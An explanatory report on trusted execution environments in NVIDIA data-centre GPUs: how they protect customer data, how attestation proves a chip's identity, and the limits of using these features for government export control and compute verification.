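# Trusted execution environments in data-centre GPUs and their use for government verification

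## Trusted hardware in the data centre and why governments want to use it

A hospital that wants an AI model to summarise its patient records will often rent computers from a cloud company, because the chips that run the model are expensive. The hospital then has to send its records to a machine it doesn't control. Encryption protects them on the way and on the disk, but not while the model is working, because the model needs them in readable form. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states that running a model requires full access to its inputs, outputs and weights (the numbers, up to a few trillion, that it learns in training). The paper adds that methods for computing on data that stay encrypted are too immature for work on this scale. An administrator at the cloud company could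 therefore, in principle, read the records from memory while the model runs.

Confidential computing closes this gap by running the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that prevents even the machine's operating system and administrators from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Hardware must enforce this protection because anyone who controls the operating system can disable or bypass software-only protection. TEEs appeal to hospitals partly for legal reasons. The medical review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* describes TEEs as a way for a cloud model to process patient data without exposing the data to the cloud's administrators, which addresses a regulatory barrier to using outside models at all.

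On a CPU, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer made of software that shares a physical computer with others, and cloud companies rent out much of their capacity this way. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU encrypts the memory with a key that the host never holds, so the host can stop the virtual machine but cannot read the data in its memory.

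Most of the arithmetic of an AI model, though, happens on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a separate chip with its own memory. NVIDIA, the American company whose GPUs dominate AI data centres, extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A setting called CC mode turns the protection on, and dedicated engines and keys on the chip provide it. In the later Blackwell generation, prompts, generated text and model weights stay protected on the CPU, in GPU memory, and on the links between CPU and GPU and between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

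The hospital still has only the cloud company's word that any of this is switched on. To check, it needs evidence from the chip itself. That evidence starts from the root of trust, which is the chip's unchangeable hardware and secret key, on which all other claims about the chip's security depend. The manufacturer burns a different key into the silicon of each chip, and the design should prevent anyone, including the owner, from reading it.

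Secure boot builds on this. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware (its low-level software) that carries a valid signature from the maker, so it will not run a version that an operator has altered.

A valid signature does not show which firmware version is running or how the chip is configured. An old release with a known vulnerability may still have a valid signature. The chip therefore takes measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of firmware or configuration that changes if even one bit of the original changes.

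In attestation, the chip signs a report of its identity and measurements with a key derived from the root of trust. The hospital, which may be on another continent, checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends with the chip maker, and compares the measurements with the values it expects. If they match, it sends the records. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which sets out a common vocabulary for attestation, gives nearly the same example, in which a healthcare system might decline to send electronic records to a system "not known to be in a good state".

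### Who trusts whom

Four parties are involved. The chip maker designs the chip and signs its firmware. The operator owns or runs the machine that contains the chip. The customer is anyone whose model, code or data run on the chip, and the verifier checks claims about the chip or its work. In the example, the cloud company is the operator and the hospital is a customer, though there may be other customers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the owner of the data from the owner of the model, because a company that licenses its model to hospitals wants to keep the weights from both the hospital and the cloud company, and the hospital wants to keep its records from both the cloud company and the model's owner.

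In the ordinary commercial arrangement, the customer relies on the chip maker for a sound design, trustworthy firmware and keys that have not leaked, and relies on the operator for little more than keeping the machine running. The customer has to take much of this on faith. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found so little public documentation of NVIDIA's system that they had to reconstruct it from patents and from the traffic they intercepted between its parts. The operator also relies on the chip maker, because it promises customers that it cannot see their data, and only the hardware can make that promise true. The chip maker does not have to trust either of them for the mechanism to work. The verifier acts for the customer. It is either a program that the customer runs or an outside service, sometimes the chip maker's, that the customer has chosen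 to trust. In both cases, it relies on the chip maker for the measurements that a healthy chip should produce.

Everybody in this arrangement wants honest attestation to succeed. A cloud company that sells confidential machines loses business when its attestation reports fail verification, and the rogue employee the hospital fears is a threat to the company too. But France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, wrote its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) partly to explain the risks end users still face when providers follow all of its guidance.

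### When the operator becomes the suspect

Governments also want to use the same hardware to check which country an exported chip is in and what someone is computing with it. The operator, who previously benefited from an honest report, may now have a reason to fake one.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, gave a US Senate committee an example of the problem on 3 December 2026. NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Huang said this was because Megaspeed apparently "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, so the episode does not prove smuggling, but it does show that a verifier depends on the party under investigation for access to the hardware.

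The customer can also come under suspicion. If a law or treaty capped the size of training runs, the company that wanted to break the cap would be the customer, or both customer and operator. Confidential computing would then hide the forbidden run as well as it hides the hospital's records. Gu and colleagues point out that the customer's confidential virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU, so anyone who compromises it undermines the GPU's protection too. A customer with something to conceal from a verifier might therefore sabotage its own virtual machine, which a hospital has no reason to do.

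The hardware's designers did not have government verification in mind, but they did assume a fairly hostile operator. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues set out, the attacker may control the host's operating system, intercept and alter traffic between the CPU and GPU, rewrite the GPU's firmware or remove the GPU from the machine. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring or memory inside, which the paper considers difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That exclusion is reasonable when the attacker is a cloud employee seeking one hospital's records, but it seems riskier when the attacker is a state or a smuggling network that owns thousands of the chips and can afford to ruin some while learning how to attack them.

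The model also leaves out availability, so nothing in the hardware stops an operator from switching the machine off. A customer can then switch to another provider, but a government gets no response and has to decide whether the chip has failed, lost its connection or been moved abroad.

An attestation report lets a customer check whether a chip is genuine and in a known state. It does not include the chip's location or how much training the chip has done, so a government that wants either has to get it from a mechanism built on top of attestation.

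### What governments want from it

Chips appeal to governments as a point of control because, unlike data or algorithms, they cannot be copied. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that a few companies dominate the supply chain, most of them in the United States or allied countries. High-end AI chips for data centres also made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect few other chips.

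The use closest to the hospital's is protecting model weights from theft. Anyone who copies a leading model's weights has the model without paying to train it. Here the developer is a customer with the government on its side, and the adversary may be a foreign intelligence service helped by someone on the operator's staff. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels for weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for systems that can withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nations. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at those levels where it is available, under three conditions. The TEE must include protections against physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must originate and stay inside the TEE, and the code that runs there must have been audited to ensure that it does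 not leak the weights. A developer might go further and seal the weights from the start of training, so that even its own staff have no direct access. The requirement for physical protection is hard to reconcile with a threat model that excludes the most sophisticated physical attacks. A TEE also does not protect copies of the weights outside it, such as a badly secured backup.

Finding diverted chips is the more urgent concern in Washington. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Huang conceded to the senators that computers containing NVIDIA's chips are being smuggled into the country. In March 2026 an indictment accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer of diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 30 November NVIDIA announced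 that it would require neoclouds (younger cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets them show the identity and location of their chips in Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA had opposed tighter controls, so this was a change of course, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but a single developer may use that many to train one frontier model, according to figures from O'Gara and colleagues, so coverage is still limited. Congress may require more through the Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills that could be included in the Senate's defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

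The most ambitious use is checking compliance with limits on AI development, whether one government imposes them or several agree on them. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any AI system whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such a rule depends on the developer's honesty unless somebody can check the figure. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a chip could help by metering its computation, ideally inside a TEE, and signing the count with its own key. A customer might also prove that it had run a particular safety evaluation, or kept weapons data out of the training set, without handing over the model or the data. Rival states have a reason to cheat on an agreement if they think the others are cheating, and evidence that each side can check weakens that reason. These uses are still some way off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026),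 which grades such mechanisms by feasibility, lists workload attestation through TEEs among those that still need research and development.

### Where opinion divides

People fall into four broad groups on these uses. The first would start with chips already in the field, which can prove their identity to a distant server. That provides much of what is needed to check roughly where they are. The second thinks confidential computing can handle the harder task of verifying workloads, with customers proving facts about their training runs from inside a TEE. The third also wants to verify workloads, but doubts that a commercial security feature can withstand a determined state, and would build new hardware instead. The fourth opposes government requirements on chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, publicly opposed mandatory chip tracking in March 2026, Newsroom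 America reports.

Much of the disagreement is over three questions that evidence can help answer. The first is whether the hardware can withstand attacks by its own owner. An owner who extracts a chip's signing key can put a valid signature on any report, which leaves checks that rely on attestation with little value. The second is what a verifier learns about the customer. O'Gara and colleagues, who see promise in these mechanisms, warn that careless versions could give governments a new means of surveillance and expose trade secrets. The third is whether the protection can cover a whole cluster at a cost operators will accept. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still called scale the central limitation, saying that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread over several of them. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA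 Blackwell GPUs* described encrypted links among the GPUs of one system, which is progress but still far from covering a hundred thousand chips.

How much each of these questions matters depends on the proposal. Location verification depends mostly on whether the owner can tamper with the chip, because it checks chips individually and does not need the customer's data. Workload verification needs good answers to all three questions.

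## How a GPU protects a customer's data

A confidential virtual machine blocks every other device in the computer from accessing its encrypted memory. Network cards and disks can still work because they only carry or store data, which can stay encrypted, but a GPU cannot because it has to hold the hospital's records and the model's weights in readable form in its own memory.

NVIDIA made the H100 GPU a second protected area, alongside one provided by the CPU. The two areas exchange encrypted messages through ordinary memory, which anyone in control of the host can read. The GPU depends on the CPU's protection, and NVIDIA supports AMD processors with SEV-SNP and Intel processors with TDX. Much of the detail comes from a reconstruction by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who added logging code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver and ran it with an H100.

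### Starting the GPU

The H100 contains several small processors and data movers, separate from the cores that do the arithmetic. In CC mode, they divide the security work between them.

| Engine | Job in CC mode | Keys shared with the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks the GSP's firmware | None |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU, agrees on a secret with the driver and takes its management commands | 6 |
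| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, checks signed commands and wipes memory | 6 |
| Copy engines | Carry data into and out of protected memory, decrypting or encrypting on the way | 32 |

The operator turns on CC mode by changing a stored setting on the GPU and resetting the GPU. NVIDIA says that during the reset, the firmware wipes the GPU's memory and internal state, sets up a hardware firewall, and only then opens the PCIe link, the standard connection between a CPU and devices such as GPUs. This order is meant to prevent an attacker on the host from using the link before the firewall is in place.

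The engines also start in a fixed order, which an NVIDIA engineer described on the company's developer forum. Some boards have a separate security chip, made by Microchip, which starts first. The FSP follows, then the GSP, then SEC2. Both the security chip and permanent start-up code inside the FSP check the FSP's firmware before it runs.

NVIDIA ships the GSP's firmware with the driver, so a driver update can include new firmware. The driver, which runs in the customer's virtual machine, loads two firmware images into ordinary, unprotected memory and sends the FSP the first image's address, hash and signature. The FSP copies that image, checks the signature and starts it. That program then copies the second image into GPU memory, checks it and starts it. An operator can tamper with the images while they are in unprotected memory, but an altered image fails the check, and altering the original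 after it has been copied has no effect.

Gu and colleagues could not observe how SEC2 starts, because the handover happens inside the chip. They infer from the driver's code that on Blackwell the order can also be reversed, with SEC2 starting the GSP.

### Agreeing on keys

The driver and the GSP must now agree on a shared secret over a link that the operator may be recording. They open a session under an industry standard, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), and carry out a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In the textbook version, both sides start from a public prime number *p* and a public number *g*. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup> mod *p*. The GPU picks a secret number *b* and sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup> mod *p*. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, modulo *p*, and both get the shared secret, *g*<sup>*ab*</sup>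 mod *p*. An eavesdropper with both messages has no practical way to compute it.

The exchange alone would also succeed with an impostor in place of the GPU. Attestation rules out an impostor, and in full CC mode the GPU accepts no work until the customer, or software in the virtual machine, has marked the GPU as ready.

The two sides use the shared secret to derive the 44 keys counted in the table. Software can use eight copy engines on an H100, and each engine has four keys. Two are for the operating system's part of the driver and two are for the customer's own programs. Within each pair, one key protects data going to the GPU and the other protects data coming back. Using separate keys limits the damage if one leaks. It also prevents an attacker from sending the driver's own message back to it as though it were the GPU's reply, because the driver would try to decrypt it with a different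 key.

### The batch goes in

Suppose the weights are already on the GPU and a batch of patient notes has reached the confidential virtual machine. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA's software then encrypts the notes inside the virtual machine's private memory, using a widely used cipher called AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. Besides the key and the data, the cipher takes an initialisation vector, a 96-bit number that changes with every message. If it did not change, identical notes would produce identical ciphertext, and an observer could tell that something had repeated.

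The cipher also produces an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the key and the whole ciphertext and makes tampering detectable. Encryption alone would hide the notes, but someone who couldn't read them could still corrupt a record by flipping bits in the ciphertext, and the change might go unnoticed.

The software puts the ciphertext and tag into a staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer, in memory that the virtual machine deliberately leaves open to other devices. The operator can read this buffer, and can also capture traffic on the PCIe link with an analyser, a common tool for testing new hardware, but both methods reveal the data only as ciphertext.

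A copy engine on the GPU fetches the message across the link and recomputes the tag. If the two tags match, the engine decrypts the notes into the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. If they differ, the transfer fails.

The changing number also prevents replay attacks, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later. Both ends keep a counter that advances after each message, and the receiver uses its own count regardless of what the message contains. If an attacker resends message 7 when the GPU's counter is at 8, the GPU checks it with the number for message 8, the tags don't match, and the copy engine rejects it. Programs can open several channels on one copy engine. The channels share the engine's keys, but each has a separate counter for each direction.

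A counter eventually runs out, and reusing a number with the same key would weaken the encryption, so the software has to replace the key before that happens. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this as automatic. But according to release notes that NVIDIA (2025) published in the same month, key replacement was not yet available for Blackwell GPUs or for Hopper's eight-GPU mode. In the eight-GPU mode, an exhausted counter crashes the application, and the remedy was to restart the virtual machine.

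Outsiders can only partly confirm that data travel this way. Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data pass between the CPU and the GPU, and could trace five of them through driver code they could read. The sixth, which carries the customer's own data, runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, and the parts of CUDA that handle the transfer are closed-source. They could see CUDA collect the right keys and call the encryption functions, which fits NVIDIA's description, but their account of the transfer itself is informed inference.

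### Commands need protection too

The GPU also needs commands, which the CPU normally writes into a queue in shared memory for the GPU to fetch and run. In CC mode, an attacker on the host could rewrite such a queue and perhaps make the GPU copy the notes somewhere else. NVIDIA therefore moved most of the queues into protected GPU memory. But the firewall blocks all CPU access to that memory, even from the customer's virtual machine, so the driver needs another way to submit its first commands.

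Gu and colleagues traced how SEC2 sets up launch channels for unified virtual memory, the system that moves data automatically between CPU and GPU memory. The driver first writes a set of commands in ordinary memory and signs them with a key it shares with SEC2. The commands are readable but contain no secrets. SEC2 checks the signature and runs the commands, which set up 16 launch channels inside protected memory, each with a partner channel that tracks its progress.

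From then on, the driver can send encrypted jobs. Each launch channel begins with a fixed sequence of commands that only decrypts a second sequence into protected memory. The second sequence decrypts the job and starts it on another copy engine. The partner channel then returns the launch channel to its starting point, ready for the next job. When a job finishes, the GPU puts an encrypted signal in the staging buffer for the driver to find.

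### Inside the GPU and back out

Once the notes are in protected memory, the GPU works on them in readable form. The H100's main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that share a package with the processor. NVIDIA does not encrypt HBM because it considers memory inside the package safe from everyday physical attack tools. Instead, the GPU protects the data by controlling access. The firewall blocks the host from reading the protected region. Once a compute engine has accessed protected memory, the GPU's memory-management hardware triggers a fault if that engine tries to reach unprotected memory. This prevents a faulty or malicious program on the GPU from writing the patient notes directly to memory the operator can read.

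The finished summaries leave through a copy engine, which encrypts anything that passes from protected to unprotected memory. It encrypts the summaries using the key for the return direction and the next number on that channel's counter, then writes them into the staging buffer. Software in the virtual machine copies the encrypted summaries into private memory, checks the tag and decrypts them. The summaries can then go back to the hospital over an ordinary encrypted internet connection.

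Old data remain in memory until something overwrites them, so the GPU also has to erase them. When the driver frees protected memory, it sends signed commands to SEC2, which fills that memory with zeros. The driver splits a large area into chunks and signs the commands for each one separately. SEC2 signals after each chunk, and after the last one the hardware also flushes its caches. When the customer leaves, the host resets the GPU. The reset destroys the session keys, and the firmware wipes the memory before the next customer arrives.

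Gu and colleagues found that this system protects the bulk of the data better than the accompanying metadata. Some queue pointers and completion signals in shared memory can still be read or altered, which is relevant to whether the protection holds against the chip's owner.

### What the host can still read

A GPU also has control registers, small storage locations that configure it and report its state. With CC mode off, an administrator on the host can read and change many of these registers, as well as the GPU's memory, over PCIe. In CC mode, a mechanism that NVIDIA calls the BAR0 decoupler is supposed to block access to all but the few registers that an operator needs to manage the hardware.

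NVIDIA does not publish a list of what remains accessible, so Gu and colleagues acted as an attacker and tried to read the H100's entire 16-megabyte register window. Their program read four bytes at a time, making about 4.2 million reads with CC mode off and the same number with it on.

| Result of the read | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 locations) |
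| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The 99.78 per cent figure exaggerates the change, because more than nine tenths of the window gave an attacker nothing useful even with CC mode off. The number of locations that returned values is a better measure. It fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, which is still a reduction of more than 99 per cent. The decoupler also returns zeros where the GPU used to return errors, so an attacker can no longer tell a hidden register from an empty address.

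The scan is limited evidence of security because it tested reading but not writing, and it counted locations without showing what they contain. Exposing one badly chosen register could do more harm than exposing a thousand temperature readings. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the remaining registers do and why they have to stay open.

### How the design arose

Researchers proposed confidential GPUs several years before they went on sale. Graviton, a 2018 design, changed the GPU's command processor, the part that receives work from the CPU. Its designers could not alter a real NVIDIA chip, so they tested the design by emulation. HIX, a year later, changed the connection between the CPU and GPU, but did not protect against hardware attacks on the PCIe link or GPU memory. Other groups tried to avoid hardware changes. Honeycomb (2023), for example, analysed GPU programs as they loaded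 to check that they were safe to run. Gu and colleagues regard the fixed hardware of commercial GPUs as one of the greatest obstacles to this research, and one that a manufacturer can remove.

NVIDIA's GPUs had a protected area of memory for decrypted video, which stopped other software from copying a film's frames as it played. Engineers at the company realised that a similar area could hold a customer's data, and built a trial version, called Ampere Protected Memory, for the Ampere generation of GPUs. Microsoft offered it to selected users of its Azure cloud. It kept data secret but not code, and it could not guarantee that an attacker had not altered either.

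Hopper added the missing protections, although the engineers asked for the hardware late in the H100's development. NVIDIA released the feature for early access in July 2023 and for general use in February 2024. NVIDIA wanted customers' existing programs to run unchanged. Gu and colleagues attribute much of the system's complexity to this requirement, because each older route between the CPU and GPU needed its own protection scheme.

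### What Blackwell and Vera Rubin add

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so companies split them across several, which constantly exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs. Hopper's protection is weakest on these links. Its eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns a whole group of GPUs to one confidential virtual machine and encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the CPU, but leaves traffic among the GPUs unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, agreed that an attacker with physical access could compromise data on those links, but said that equipment for decoding a proprietary connection may be hard to get.

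Blackwell encrypts the data that GPUs send each other over NVLink. Gu and colleagues explain that neither GPU can read the other's protected memory, so the sender encrypts the data into a small unprotected area of its own memory, and the receiver copies it from there and decrypts it. Each pair of GPUs needs its own keys, so a group of eight needs keys for 28 pairs. According to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another forum thread, Blackwell has dedicated circuits on the links that encrypt at close to full speed.

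Software support came later than the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur described groups of eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink in August 2025, but NVIDIA's software still supported only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine, according to that month's release notes. A forum user later confirmed that eight B200s were working with the newer 590 driver. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists both the B200 and the B300 as supporting this setup.

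Blackwell also has the hardware to work without the staging buffer. Under two standards, TDISP and IDE, the CPU can give the GPU access to the virtual machine's private memory, and the PCIe link encrypts everything that crosses it. This would remove much of the complex software described above and the risk that a programmer forgets to encrypt something. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. Gu and colleagues report, based on the notes for the 590 driver, that Hopper and Blackwell both still relied on staging buffers. Linux added initial support for the link encryption in February 2026.

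It is unclear whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their on-package memory (HBM). *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) states that the B100, an early Blackwell model, introduced HBM encryption, but it cites no source for this and tested only an H100. NVIDIA's documents do not confirm the claim. The August 2025 release notes mention memory encryption for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the processor's package, where an attacker can reach the wiring more easily. The B200 entry in the same notes does not mention it, and Nertney and Mandakolathur, who describe the new NVLink encryption, do not mention HBM encryption either. NVIDIA would have had good reason to advertise the feature, so the omission is evidence against the claim but does not disprove it. A cautious verifier should assume that anyone who can get inside a B200's package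 can read the data in its memory.

Vera Rubin, the third generation, extends the protected area to a whole rack. Its NVL72 system joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs into what NVIDIA describes as one security domain. When the system was announced in January 2026, VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every bus in the rack. NVIDIA now says the system is in full production. NVIDIA also says the design protects memory, which does not necessarily mean that it encrypts the HBM.

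A Vera Rubin rack also changes which companies the customer has to rely on. With an H100, AMD or Intel makes the part that protects the virtual machine and NVIDIA makes the part that protects the GPU, but NVIDIA designs both parts in the rack.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Encryption between GPUs | No | Yes | Yes |
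| Encryption of on-package memory | No | Disputed | Not stated |

### Other makers' chips

Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA's was the only TEE entering the market on a large scale for accelerators, the general name for chips such as GPUs that speed up AI work. Their claim was about deployment, so AMD's Instinct, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Intel's Gaudi or Huawei's Ascend could still have comparable protection, and each would need its own examination. Researchers have also designed TEEs for accelerators other than NVIDIA's. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 design for the IPU, an AI chip from the British company Graphcore, and a 2022 design for neural processing units, a broad class of AI chips. They note that researchers generally had more freedom to customise the hardware in such cases.

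AMD and Intel both offer confidential virtual machines on their CPUs, but these alone do not protect data sent to an attached accelerator. The data have to leave the CPU's protected memory, and the accelerator has to decrypt them and keep the host away from the result. To match the H100, an accelerator would need its own secret key, firmware that it checks before running, a barrier against access by the host, and encrypted connections. A rule written around NVIDIA's feature might therefore leave out part of the market. This gap would matter most in an agreement that included China, because such an agreement would have to cover Chinese chips such as Huawei's.

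NVIDIA supports CC mode on some chips meant for China. The August 2025 release notes list the firmware needed to run it on the H800 and the H20, two models that NVIDIA adapted for Chinese buyers under earlier American export rules.

### An optional mode and closed firmware

All of these protections depend on a setting that the operator controls. An H100 can run with CC mode off, with it on, or in a developer mode that keeps the encryption but re-enables the performance counters that programmers use to find slow code. The host switches between them with a command over PCIe or through the small management computer that technicians use to reach a server remotely. This is harmless in the ordinary commercial arrangement, because the customer can check the mode by attestation and refuse to send data if it is wrong. A government has no data to withhold, so if its verification scheme depends on CC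 mode, it has to require operators to turn the mode on and then check whether they have.

NVIDIA introduced a version called Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It gives an AI developer a dedicated server and lets the developer operate and verify the whole environment itself, while the hardware provider stays outside the trusted boundary. This suits a developer who fears that the cloud company's staff will steal its weights. It is less helpful to a government that suspects the developer, because the developer then runs both the host and the work on it.

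The firmware is also largely closed. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and some of its attestation tools, but not the code that runs on the GPU's security engines or the central parts of CUDA. It is not even clear which engine does which job. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA's engineers said that the FSP set up CC mode and performed attestation, while the company's patents assign both jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved the work from one engine to the other, and argue that this doesn't affect security because both are inside the trusted boundary. That argument is reasonable for a hospital that has already decided to trust NVIDIA, but a foreign government relying on the same chips for a treaty would have to trust an American company's code without being able to read it.

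## How a GPU proves what it is

The hospital checks the GPU's mode by attestation. According to NVIDIA, this typically happens once, at start-up, before the virtual machine receives any secrets. A government verifier using today's chips would have to follow the same procedure.

### From a fused key to a signed report

NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each GPU. The GPU signs data with the private half of the key, and anyone with the public half can check the signature but cannot forge one.

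The GPU signs its reports with a different key, the attestation key. Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU derives this key from its fused secret and measurements of specific firmware, then signs a certificate for it with the device identity key. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI inside CPU and GPU TEEs, gives a similar account and adds that the derivation happens at start-up. A GPU with a different version of that firmware therefore gets a different attestation key. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results of a completed check, including whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report. A key stolen from a GPU with flawed firmware should therefore be useless for signing reports that name a repaired version.

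The verifier does not already have this GPU's public key, so it must check that the key belongs to an NVIDIA chip. It does this using a chain of certificates, signed statements of who holds a public key, that links the GPU's key to one the verifier already has. The chain has five certificates, in this order: the attestation certificate, the device identity certificate for that one chip, and NVIDIA's provisioner, model and root certificates. The verifier gets the first two from the GPU and the other three from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it, so the verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy of NVIDIA's.

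A signature made with a stolen key still looks valid, so the verifier checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. It does this through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Each query contains a random number that the reply must repeat, so an attacker cannot reuse a reply from before the revocation. Revocation matters more here than on the web, where certificates expire regularly. A sample result published by Intel (2026) shows GPU certificates that expire on 31 December 9999, so a stolen device key would remain usable until NVIDIA learned of the theft and revoked the certificate.

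The verifier also sends the GPU a nonce, a fresh random 32-byte value, which the GPU includes in the report before signing it. An operator who has changed the firmware cannot reuse a good report saved before the change, because it contains the wrong nonce. The operator could still forward the nonce to a GPU with unmodified firmware elsewhere.

The report contains 64 measurement records. Each consists of a format description, a size and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU board). The verifier checks the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate.

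### What the hashes have to match

To check a hash, the verifier needs to know its expected value. Whenever NVIDIA builds a new driver or VBIOS, it also produces a reference integrity manifest, a signed file of the permitted hashes. According to NVIDIA, the measurements cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the GPU's state after start-up, some settings that change while it runs, and the small programs that the driver loads onto it. Anyone can query the company's manifest service. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, lists manifests for switches and network cards as well as GPUs.

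The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads the two matching manifests and checks their signatures. It then compares the records with the permitted values. If any record differs, the GPU fails the check. If they all match, the customer can mark the GPU as ready for work.

The report determines which manifests the verifier downloads, so an old driver release with a known flaw will still match the manifest for that release. A careful verifier therefore also needs its own list of acceptable versions. Intel gives sample rules that accept only one named driver version.

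The "driver" manifest also leaves out the main driver. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum altered that driver, loaded it and found that the GPU still passed attestation. The reply in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explained that the measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". This gap is serious because the driver negotiates the keys that protect the hospital's data. CENSUS, a security firm, tested an H100 on Google's cloud and warned in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) that a malicious driver could tamper with that negotiation. Evidence that the driver is sound therefore has to come from the CPU.

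### Who makes the comparison

NVIDIA offers three ways to check a report.

| Option | Who compares the report | What NVIDIA still provides |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Attestation Service | NVIDIA, in its cloud | Reference values, revocation status and the verdict |
| Local verifier | The customer's own machine | Reference values and revocation status |
| Trust Outpost | The customer's own data centre | Reference values and revocation data for the customer to store, under an agreement |

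The remote service returns a signed token with the results. NVIDIA runs the service inside its own attested TEE to protect it from tampering. The company also collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU that uses the service, which could help link a chip to a customer.

NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates the security of the remote service "Highest" and that of the other two "High". This makes sense for a hospital, which already relies on NVIDIA and is more likely to make a mistake in its own set-up than to be betrayed by NVIDIA. A foreign government might well rate the remote service below the other two.

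The same comparison lists "Zero network dependencies after setup" for the local verifier, but NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* says that it contacts NVIDIA's manifest and OCSP services. A disconnected verifier could work from saved files, but it would not detect certificates that NVIDIA revoked after those files were saved. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends Trust Outpost for isolated networks and for organisations with strict rules on where data may go, but Trust Outpost would have the same problem whenever its stored data was out of date.

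### Combining CPU and GPU evidence

A GPU report covers only half of the protected system. The hospital also needs to know that the virtual machine is confidential and contains the right software, and this evidence comes from the CPU maker. Intel Trust Authority, an online service run by Intel, checks both halves in one request:

1. Software in the virtual machine collects a signed report from the CPU, which Intel calls a quote, and a report from each of up to eight GPUs.
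2. Intel's service checks the CPU quote and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's remote service.
3. NVIDIA checks the GPU reports and returns its signed token.
4. Intel checks the signature on NVIDIA's token and places the token inside its own.

The customer then has a single token to examine. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs* (Yeluri, Yoon et al.) describes Intel and NVIDIA's original joint design, in which a key server releases the keys for the model and the data only after both the CPU and the GPU have passed attestation.

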